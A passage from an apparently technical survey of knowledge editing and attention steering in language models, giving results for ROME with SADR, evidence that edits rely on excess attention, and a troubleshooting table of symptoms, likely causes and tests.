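Here $a_{l,h}$ and $a'_{l,h}$ are the last token's attention weights before and after the edit. $H_l$ contains only the heads in layer $l$ that now attend to the subject more than any head in that layer did originally. Restricting all heads worked less well.

The table shows how often each model preferred the true answer, in percent.

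| Model and question | Before the edit | ROME | ROME with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, other properties of the subject | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-J, similar subject after a mention | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, other properties | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, similar subject after a mention | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, other properties | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, similar subject after a mention | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 |

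SADR reduces the damage in every row of the table but repairs only part of it, especially for other properties of the edited subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about that subject. SADR also weakens the edit itself. In GPT-J, the share of reworded questions on which the model preferred the new fact fell only from 99.6 to 96.4 percent, but the average probability of the new fact on those questions fell from 76.9 to 53.7 percent.

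Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that this damage occurs because such edits depend on excess attention to succeed. They trained one mask that deletes a fixed selection of entries from the edited matrix. Removing 10 percent of the entries made GPT-2 XL rank the original fact above the edited one again for 82 percent of ROME edits that the mask had not been trained on, so the old facts were still in the model. When they applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

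Excess attention seems necessary for editing many facts, but not all. Holmov and colleagues call it necessary, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without it. When Wang and colleagues stopped the search from working through the attention weights, about half of 100 facts were still inserted with a probability above 95 percent.

General language scores may not reveal the problem. MEMIT, a related method, raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only from 17.8 to 17.9 when it inserted 1,000 facts at once, yet most of its edits depended on a similar set of entries. Wang and colleagues studied single edits, but damage can build up over many edits. *KLOD* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether earlier edits and general abilities survive, as well as whether unrelated facts stay the same.

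### Symptoms, likely causes and tests

The causes in this table are starting points, since one symptom can have several causes.

| Route | Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting at inference | The reply follows the instruction but ignores the question | The boosted span took attention from the rest of the prompt | Score relevance at every strength, starting from a boost of 1 |
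| Reweighting at inference | Scores on ordinary questions fall | The software weakens the user's message or steers heads with other functions | Repeat without the suppression, then with fewer heads |
| Reweighting at inference | Answers change although the prompt has no marked span | A software error, such as a hook left in place | Compare attention scores with the untouched model's |
| Training attention to forget or prioritise | Arithmetic gets worse while retained facts survive | The retain set contains no arithmetic | Run GSM8K before and after, then add arithmetic to the retain set and retrain |
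| Training attention to forget or prioritise | The model refuses or garbles questions it should answer | Training spread beyond the forget set or the conflicting prompts | Ask about similar subjects and use prompts without a conflict |
| Activation steering | The model says that information in the prompt is missing | Attention moved away from the focus set | Measure the focus set's attention mass, then try SKOP if the vector acts on queries |
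| Activation steering | The text turns repetitive or breaks into fragments | The vector is too strong or acts on too many tokens | Lower the strength, then steer only the last token of the prompt |
| Inserting a fact | The new answer appears in reply to other questions | Later heads attend too much to the edited subject | Mention the subject in unrelated questions, then restore the original attention weights |
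| Inserting a fact | Abilities decline as edits accumulate | Small changes to the same layers add up | Repeat all tests after each batch of edits |
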